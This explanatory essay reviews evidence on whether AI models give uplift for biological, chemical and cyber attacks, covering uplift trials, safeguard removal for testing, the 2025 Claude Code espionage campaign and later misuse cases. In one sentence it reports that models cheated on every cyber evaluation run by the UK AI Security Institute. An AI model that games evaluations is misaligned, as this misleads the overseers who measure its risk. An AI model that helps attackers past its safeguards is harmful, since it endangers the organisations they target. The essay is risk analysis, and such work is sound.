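OpenAI's practice in other tests suggests that the safeguards were off. A few months earlier, it had built a version of GPT-4o without refusals for the same kind of test, and its rules based the "high" rating on risk before safeguards. In 2025 it again used versions trained not to refuse when it tested its gpt-oss models. For three rival open models included for comparison, OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get past refusals, treating jailbreaking as a routine step in measuring the capabilities of other companies' models.

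The o1 comparison didn't measure what a jailbroken model would write, so applying it to attackers requires assuming that a jailbreak largely preserves the quality of the answers. The UK AI Security Institute later found that this was true of its universal jailbreaks of other models.

### Did OpenAI show that novices couldn't benefit?

*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* argues that the company had weak grounds for ruling out "high". A test can show that a model is unable to help novices only if the test is clearly easier than helping one and the model clearly fails it. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version, before it had finished developing a hands-on laboratory test, and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead:

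- On spotting errors in laboratory procedures, o1-preview scored 81%. Experts with Google scored about 79%.
- On obscure practical knowledge about dangerous biology, a nearly finished version scored 69.1%. OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison.
- On planning work with DNA, the nearly finished version scored 39.4%. Experts scored 60%, and guessing would score 20%.

Only the third result comes close to a clear failure. That test was designed to see whether models could help professional biologists, so a model might fail it and still be useful to a beginner. The tests therefore couldn't show whether o1 deserved a "high" rating. The analysis also credits OpenAI with publishing enough detail for outsiders to check, which other companies often didn't.

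According to NIST, the US standards agency, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes also tested o1's biological capabilities before its release. They compared it with four other models and intended the results only as a measure of relative capability, so the tests didn't fill the gap either.

### Why a better plan is not a weapon

The January 2025 report divides making a weapon into planning, acquiring materials, laboratory work, producing enough of the agent in a stable form, and delivering it. A chatbot can help most with planning, because planning involves finding and combining information. Laws and suppliers' checks restrict access to many of the materials. Laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people normally gain by doing the work and that written instructions tend to leave out. Even state weapons programmes with money, buildings and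 trained staff have failed at production and delivery.

Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of succeeding at each of four stages, so the chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. If AI raises the chance at the planning stage to nine in ten, the overall chance becomes nine in 10,000. The attacker is now nine times as likely to succeed, but still fails more than 99.9% of the time. People can agree on these figures and still disagree about how alarming they are, depending on whether they focus on the ninefold increase or the remaining failure rate.

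AI might also help with the later stages. The January 2025 report says that o1 scored 100% on simulated mass production tasks and 80% on simulated delivery tasks, but that details of the tests weren't available. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how closely the tests resembled the real difficulties. The report also warns that o1's laboratory instructions often left out crucial safety information, so someone following them could be injured.

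### What the writers didn't know

The International AI Safety Report 2025 acknowledged gaps in the evidence. OpenAI hadn't measured o1's usefulness to novices, and nobody had published a trial of novices doing laboratory work under a chatbot's instruction. Governments keep much of the evidence about real weapons programmes secret, companies withhold test results that could point people towards dangerous methods, and testing with real weapons is often illegal.

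Evaluators also disagreed about who counts as a novice. Some meant any member of the public, and others meant people with a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject. An "expert" could be someone with a new PhD or someone with decades of specialist work. A finding that AI helps novices could therefore apply to most adults or only to a few million science graduates.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 calls the models' practical use to novices uncertain in its summary box, but its main text states that the evidence "suggests" that AI increases weapons risks by helping novices to create or access existing weapons. The evidence it describes better supports the summary, because it was mostly about the quality of written plans, and the most striking results compared a model with experts.

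### Knowledge tests after January 2025

Models soon overtook experts on harder tests of practical knowledge. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model when the test came out in 2025 was OpenAI's o3, which scored 43.8%. Virologists scored 22.1% on questions within their own specialities, and o3 outperformed 94% of them.

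Both scores look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would be correct at most one time in 16, and about one time in 1,000 on a question with ten statements.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates the virology test as much more informative than two older ones, because it targets tacit knowledge that would matter in practice. One older test covers textbook-style dangerous knowledge. In the other, the source of o1's 81%, models look for errors that the test's makers planted in published procedures. Even so, the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and someone who can describe how to fix an experiment may not be able to do it.

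Refusals can also hide a model's knowledge, as they did with gpt-oss. SecureBio reports that two leading models refused 35% to 90% of the questions on some of its tests, but scored higher than other models on the questions they answered.

By late 2026, people could download models that did at least as well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the company's new open-weight model, Beam, and 12 other open models on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, while experts scored 31% on questions chosen to suit their expertise. Since anyone can remove an open model's refusals, safeguards no longer prevent people from getting this level of knowledge.

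Evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner. Reflection AI used a public multiple-choice test on which the open models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The test leaves out anything its writers considered too sensitive, so the scores mostly reflect knowledge of general chemistry.

### What the February 2026 edition concluded

Bengio and colleagues kept the overall hedge in the second full edition, writing that "substantial uncertainty" remained about how much AI raises biological and chemical risk. But they made stronger claims about the evidence than in the first edition, writing that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggested AI could help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, though larger studies were needed to confirm this.

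Bengio and colleagues' main new evidence was a trial, for which they cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, in which models without the relevant safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but Bengio and colleagues thought these were too small, may have recruited unrepresentative people, and had quickly gone out of date. The first two objections could also apply to the results that did show an effect. They also noted an open dispute about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables people who know very little.

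The edition mentions another trial, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, whose results had not yet been published. They seem to have come out two weeks later, in one of two large studies published that month.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, some using AI and others only the internet. Another 47 people, who had a technical background and could program, worked on longer tasks, also with either AI or only the internet. Those using AI could choose between several leading models from mid-2025 and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

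| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology task, with a key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the first two tests, the novices with AI also beat experts without it, who scored 22.2% and 31%. The fourth result is the exception. The researchers had given everyone the most important scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the step where AI would have helped most, finding the right source.

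Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as "4.16 times more accurate", but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes relative to failures in each group. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large increase, of roughly three and a half times.

On many tests, however, the best model did better alone than the novices did with its help. The novices sometimes distrusted a correct answer or didn't know what to ask. A score for the model alone can therefore exaggerate how much the model would help a novice.

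The study also found that 89.6% of the people using AI gave no indication that they had trouble getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely hindered dangerous use in realistic conditions. The figure doesn't quite support this, because people who had trouble may not have mentioned it, and some participants had experience testing AI models. The questions were also about sensitive science and didn't ask for a weapon, so many may not have triggered a refusal. But if dangerous knowledge can be put together from questions that look like ordinary research, an attacker may be able to get much of it without a jailbreak.

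### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the kind of trial that the January 2025 report had found missing. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the work or told them which materials to pick from the stock list.

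The models in the trial ran without the companies' safety classifiers, although the models presumably still had their refusal training. The trial therefore comes close to measuring what an attacker would gain after getting past the classifiers.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference easily explained by chance. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without it, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

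The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use, and beginners couldn't tell. The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show careful handling. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to think it less useful, while the group without it became more convinced it would have helped.

### What the null result can and can't show

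The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

The more detailed results point to a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants reached the step in the AI group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 chatbots on complete beginners, but only weak evidence about smaller effects.

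The trial is also firm evidence that laboratory work was hard. Of the 77 people who had the best chatbots available, a stocked laboratory and eight weeks, 73 didn't finish the core tasks. A real attacker would first have to find the materials and equipment, then combine all the steps, neither of which the trial required.

The trial's results may not apply to newer models, because models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and expect people to get better at using AI as well. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who might gain far more than beginners because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

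### A trial with newer models

Reflection AI tested novices again before releasing Beam in November 2026. Twenty people with no science education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a stronger open model. An expert marked the plans against 14 requirements.

Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. Yet both models had scored more than twice as high as experts on the virology test. This is the clearest sign so far that a model's score is a poor guide to what a beginner can do with the model in an afternoon.

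Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The low scores fit that conclusion, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure uplift directly. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Ten people per group is too few to tell whether this was luck, unusual skill or something that one user in ten could repeat. The average matters less here than it would in a drug trial, because a single capable attacker could do enormous harm.

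The result is also difficult to apply to misuse. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, and the company did not report trying to remove those refusals for the trial, which an attacker could do. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection AI reported that its own laboratory trials, for more capable models, were at an early stage.

### How companies rate their models

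AI companies have raised their models' biological risk ratings faster than the trial evidence has strengthened. In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as "high" in biology, one level above o1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" rules, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning. These ratings led to stronger safeguards that year, although Bengio and colleagues note that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had definitive evidence of the danger.

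Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and depends on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as reaching CB-1 in July 2026, and did the same with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

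The lower rating is still partly precautionary. The newsletter *Behold Mythos!* reported that when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make such weapons. But if a company treats its model as able to give this help, it can't also argue that a jailbreak would be harmless because the model knows too little, so its case for releasing the model depends on the safeguards.

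The judgement on novel weapons is harder to check. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review from September 2026, says its reviewers knew of no new automated test for the higher threshold since May. It urges Anthropic to develop new ones with other organisations, run more tests with people, and allow independent assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists a change to the threshold itself, so judgements from before and after that month may apply different standards.

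At least one reported case occurred outside a test. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that "could support" biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording doesn't establish that the scientists meant to build a weapon or that Claude gave them anything they lacked. But the case involved scientists, while nearly all the recent trials have studied beginners.

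## Evidence that AI helps with cyberattacks

A cyberattack happens mostly on computers, so an AI agent can carry it out as well as give advice about it. Making a biological weapon, by contrast, takes laboratory work that no chatbot can do. In late 2024 agents were still bad at carrying out cyberattacks, and section 2.1.3 of the International AI Safety Report 2025 calls the risks "growing but currently limited".

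### What the tests showed in 2024

Suppose a criminal wants the hardware chain's customer records. He starts with reconnaissance, studying the chain's website, software and staff for possible ways in. Next he needs either a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers didn't intend) or an employee he can trick into giving up a password. Once inside, he tries to gain administrator privileges and move from the first computer to the ones that hold the records. Finally he copies the records, or locks them and demands a ransom. He has to get through every stage, and a single wrong character in a command can make a step fail.

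Most tests in 2024 covered only part of a cyberattack. In a capture-the-flag test, the organisers hide a piece of text, the "flag", behind a deliberate weakness in a computer or program. The model passes if it exploits the weakness and reports the flag. This makes scoring easy, but the setup reveals that there is a weakness to find, and nobody tries to stop the model.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 describes quick progress from a low base. In a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities in a set of software, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, which was four months older. On Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, the best score rose from 10% in March 2024 to 17.5% in June. Without guidance, models solved no task that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

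Models in the competition could read the software's source code. Breaking into a system without seeing its inner workings is harder, which may explain part of the gap between 79% and 17.5%.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 warned that such scores could be too high, because models may have seen the tasks or their solutions during training. They could also be too low, because a near miss counts as a failure even if a person with moderate experience could easily finish the task.

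There was little evidence from real attacks. State-sponsored hackers had reportedly used AI for routine tasks such as translating technical papers and fixing scripts. No published system had broken into a real network by itself. OpenAI rated o1 "low" for cyber risk, one level below its rating for biology.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 says AI would favour attackers only under certain conditions. AI might automate attacks but not the matching defensive work, or attackers might get the best AI while hospitals and small firms couldn't afford it. The report calls AI's overall effect on the balance between attackers and defenders unclear.

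### Telling an attacker from a defender

A programmer at a hardware chain who wants to make its website more secure might give a model the site's code and ask it to find any flaws and prove they are real. A criminal who had obtained the code could send the same message. Proving that a flaw is real often means writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, and companies pay specialists to attack their systems this way.

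A developer can refuse the most dangerous biology requests without turning away many legitimate users, because very few people need to know how to mass-produce a pathogen. A similar rule for cyberattacks would block many of the people who keep computers safe. Refusing to describe a flaw in a website also doesn't remove the flaw. If the website's programmer gets a refusal and a criminal gets an answer from another model, the refusal has left the website's owner worse off.

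The benefits to defenders are already large. In 2024, Google used AI to find an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before it could do harm. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Horne said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. He credited AI with helping to find and fix them faster.

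Developers have responded by assessing users as well as their requests. GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence when they come from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of these users to cover more context. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has vetted.

These methods work only if the company knows who is using the account. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a criminal trade in stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Someone using a stolen key looks like the legitimate customer, who also pays the bill. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude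 model, but never gained access to it.

### From puzzles to whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute's tests provide the longest public record of how fast AI's cyber abilities have grown. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute as saying that the best models two years earlier "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch.

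The institute also estimates the length of the longest tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that models can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold under the earlier estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend as well, and the institute couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or a faster trend.

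The institute builds cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which success on separate tasks doesn't show. These ranges are simulated networks that the model has to break into and work its way through. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company with weak defences.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range yet. The range has stronger security, and its builders left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) adds in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

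| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, a difference far too large to be luck. The model may still fail sometimes, since one with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in 20. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

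### What the network tests leave out

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so the result shows what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards completely. Someone using the public version would have to keep the model cooperating for many hours without the developer noticing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that the simulated company had no security team watching for intruders.

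The lack of a security team in Zero Energy may matter most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average success rate on vulnerability research and exploitation was 100%, up from Sol's 85%, but on evasion (avoiding detection) it was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. A model could therefore have become much better at breaking in without getting better at hiding, and Zero Energy would give it full credit for breaking in while hardly testing whether it can hide.

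Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning systems with very strong protection. This finding is in tension with OpenAI's own rating. OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it couldn't rule this level out, and the institute said the Zero Energy results supported a "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

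The two evaluators may define "hardened" differently. Zero Energy follows many recommended practices, more than a lot of real companies do, but a bank or an intelligence agency would probably add more. Both evaluators' tests show that Astra can defeat ordinary defences, but it remains unclear whether it can defeat the best ones.

Scores on cyber tests can also overstate or understate a model's skill. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which could make them look more skilled than they are. It also found that agents can solve harder tasks when they are allowed to use more computing, so a test with a low limit may miss what an attacker with more computing could do.

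Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These were accidents, not misuse, but they show that a model can get into some real systems without advanced skills.

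### The espionage campaign of 2025

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found it unclear how widely people used jailbreaks to cause harm outside research. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case since then. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that had got past Claude's safeguards and was using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group.

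Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into some of the most valuable ones. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote and ran exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but humans made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, and decided which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

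Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check what it told them. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, at least with the models of that time.

Several security researchers doubted the account. CyberScoop reports that Kevin Beaumont criticised its lack of transparency and argued that existing tools could already do what it described. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, he also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Daniel Card dismissed the report as marketing. Dan Tentler doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of AI models than other people do.

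Beaumont's complaint about transparency is fair. The 80 to 90% figure comes from Anthropic's analysis of its own records, which outsiders can't inspect, and the company sells Claude as a tool for defenders. His other objection is less damaging, because Anthropic itself wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Its main claim was that AI did work that would otherwise have needed a team of experienced hackers. The doubts about autonomy were stronger in 2025 than they are now, since later models have broken into whole simulated networks without help.

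### Later cases

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware. The analysis covers only people Anthropic caught, who may be less careful than those it missed.

The September 2026 threat report covers December 2025 to August 2026. In a majority of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what came back. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so that majority says little about ordinary misuse. Four of the cases show how varied the attackers were:

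- A group whose methods match Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In a separate intrusion in North Africa, it took over 300,000 national identity records. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did.
- Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion group breached a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another intrusion they went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.
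- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a single month.
- A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks. The last two cases support this better than the first, because a state espionage service would have had skilled staff anyway. Even in the first case, automation seems to have helped the attacker. Defenders used to set attackers back by learning to recognise their tools, but attackers can now replace those tools quickly.

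The 2026 report addresses some of the criticism of the 2025 one by including indicators of compromise for several of the groups and noting that Microsoft had described part of the Russian operation's methods in July. Microsoft's account is independent evidence that such attacks took place, but the evidence of how much Claude contributed still comes from Anthropic.

The cases are also weaker evidence about jailbreaks than about misuse, because the descriptions focus on what the attackers did with Claude and give little detail about what it refused. Some attackers may have had to get around its safeguards, while others may have asked for what looked like routine programming or security work, which a model would normally help with. Both count as failures to prevent misuse, but making models harder to jailbreak would address only the first kind.

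Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models used in these cases. That is encouraging, but Mythos 5 came out only in June, near the end of the period. Criminals may also have stayed with models that were easier to get and good enough for their purposes.

### Whether attacks have increased

For most of 2026, officials saw AI finding many more flaws but no matching rise in attacks. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in cyberattacks. According to Martin, experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation by 3 November.

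Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements may be right, because AI can help with a growing share of attacks before the total changes much. The NCSC might also have learned of some incidents late. It gave no count, so the size of the rise is unknown.

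The NCSC blamed agentic frameworks, programs that let AI models run hacking tools by themselves. Security teams built these frameworks to test their own defences. The one getting the most attention, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

According to the NCSC, these frameworks don't exploit new kinds of weakness or give a typical attacker abilities he couldn't get elsewhere. But they are faster, more thorough and cheaper than a person, so they can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. AI therefore seems to help attackers mostly by increasing the scale at which they can work, which a test of whether AI enables something new would miss.

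The frameworks often run on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AI Security Institute, 8 December 2026) fits that estimate. Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights in November, and the model matched a Claude model from June on three new cyber ranges, though neither finished the hardest one. If the gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy by the middle of 2027, and anyone could remove its safeguards.

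The International AI Safety Report 2025 left open whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, has since given a tentative official answer. He thinks it favours attackers, at least in the short term, because defenders can't yet rely on autonomous AI to protect their systems. This is the first of the two conditions the report named. A hardware chain can't let an experimental agent shut down its tills, whereas a criminal whose agent crashes a server can try another target.

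However, the NCSC describes the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, which fits Astra's poor score on evasion. It says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, but warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. After the Zero Energy result, the agency used stronger language in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), arguing that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

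## How the report weighed weak safeguards against uncertain harm

It is easy to assume that if people can get past an AI model's safeguards, the model must be dangerous. But weak safeguards lead to serious harm only if four things are true:

1. People who want to do harm can get past the safeguards.
2. The model then gives them help that works.
3. They lacked that help and couldn't have got it elsewhere.
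4. They go on to attempt an attack.

The International AI Safety Report (January 2025) discusses all four, but in separate chapters and with very different degrees of confidence. The table summarises its position on weapons and cyberattacks.

| Premise | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| People can get past the safeguards | Almost no doubt, for leading models in general | The same |
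| The model gives real help | Growing evidence, but uncertain for novices | Yes, on tasks of low and medium complexity |
| Attackers lacked that help | Partly: they would still need materials, expertise and laboratory work | Partly: AI saves effort, but attackers still need expert knowledge |
| Attackers will try | Much of the evidence is secret | State-sponsored groups had reportedly begun using AI |

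The argument that weak safeguards lead to harm is stronger for fake images and fraud than for biological weapons. The January 2025 report lists scams, sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material among the harms already well established, although it says that reliable statistics on their frequency are lacking. A model that produces a fake nude picture of a classmate has done nearly everything the user needs, while someone with a good plan for a biological weapon still has to make the weapon.

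### Why there is no overall estimate

The International AI Safety Report 2025 defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Estimating the risk from weak safeguards would have required putting a probability on each of the four premises and combining them, which the report does not do.

The finding about safeguards can't settle the matter, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 95% chance that attackers can get past the safeguards, and a 50% chance that each of the three later premises is true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 12%. If new research proved the first premise, the result would rise only to 12.5%. By January 2025 there was already plenty of research on jailbreaks, so another study would have added little. A good study of whether the help makes a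 difference could have changed the estimate much more.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 does not put a number on the risk, and two of its sections help explain why. Section 3.3 explains that nobody can turn test results into reliable risk figures without strong assumptions about how people will use a model. Section 3.1 notes that the right way to manage misuse depends on how skilled real attackers are, and governments keep much of what they know about that secret.

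Section 3.1 compares AI with nuclear power. Some nuclear regulators make reactor operators calculate the probability of particular accidents and keep it below a fixed limit. The report says this is not yet typical for general-purpose AI, because so much about it is hard to quantify. Misuse is especially hard to quantify because attackers, unlike reactor equipment, change their methods when a defence works.

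So leaving out a number was reasonable, but the report could still have listed the four premises in one place and briefly stated the level of confidence in each. Someone who reads only the chapter on safeguards learns that they are weak, but has to look in other chapters to find out how uncertain the harm is.

### Marginal risk

The third premise is about marginal risk, which the International AI Safety Report 2025 defines in section 2.4 as the additional risk from a model or system "compared to a relevant baseline", such as the risk from technology that doesn't use AI. It reports that experts broadly agree the release of open-weight models should be judged by marginal risk, but that most research at the time didn't measure it.

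Here is an example, again with invented numbers. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with a model's full help. The number of extra successful attacks to expect is:

attempts × share who get past the safeguards × rise in the chance of success

If half the attackers get past the safeguards, the expected number of extra successes is 100 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5. If stronger safeguards let only a tenth of them through, it falls to 0.1. But if the model's help leaves the chance of success at 1%, there are no extra successes, regardless of the safeguards.

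The formula uses averages, which can hide the most dangerous attackers. Suppose only the ten most skilled of the 100 attackers get past the safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success from 5% to 15%. That gives one extra success on average, twice as many as in the first case, where half of the attackers got through. The skills that help someone find a jailbreak may also help them use the model's answers, so a safeguard that stops 90% of attackers could prevent much less than 90% of the harm.

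The example also assumes that the same number of people attempt an attack with or without AI. If a chatbot made an attack look easier and 50 more people tried it, the old 1% success rate would result in 0.5 extra successes on average, even if the chatbot's help were worthless.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. The January 2025 report mentions both closed models and other technologies as possible baselines. A new open model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with an open model released a month earlier. The report warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each release may add only a little risk to what existed before, but many small increases can add up to one that nobody would have accepted at the start.

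Suppose each new model raises the risk by 10% over the one before. After ten releases, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its original level, although no single release looked alarming. If a regulator had initially set the limit at double the original risk, the eighth release would have exceeded it.

This is why Bengio and his colleagues say that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on the risk they will tolerate. Without one, every developer can justify its model's risk by comparing it with rivals' models. OpenAI's researchers partly did this when they compared gpt-oss with other open models, and the next developer can now use gpt-oss for the same comparison.

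The report notes that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. For example, if every DNA supplier screened its orders well, a good plan for a biological weapon would be less useful.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face an evidence dilemma because they have to decide what to do before anyone has filled these gaps. The International AI Safety Report 2025 warns that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If governments wait for better evidence, a risk may arrive before they are ready, and it may then be too late to reduce it.

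The dilemma is most difficult when a risk appears suddenly. The report's example is cheating at school and university, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of students getting access to general-purpose AI. Teachers could adapt after the cheating had spread, but governments would find it much harder to adapt to a new pathogen after its release.

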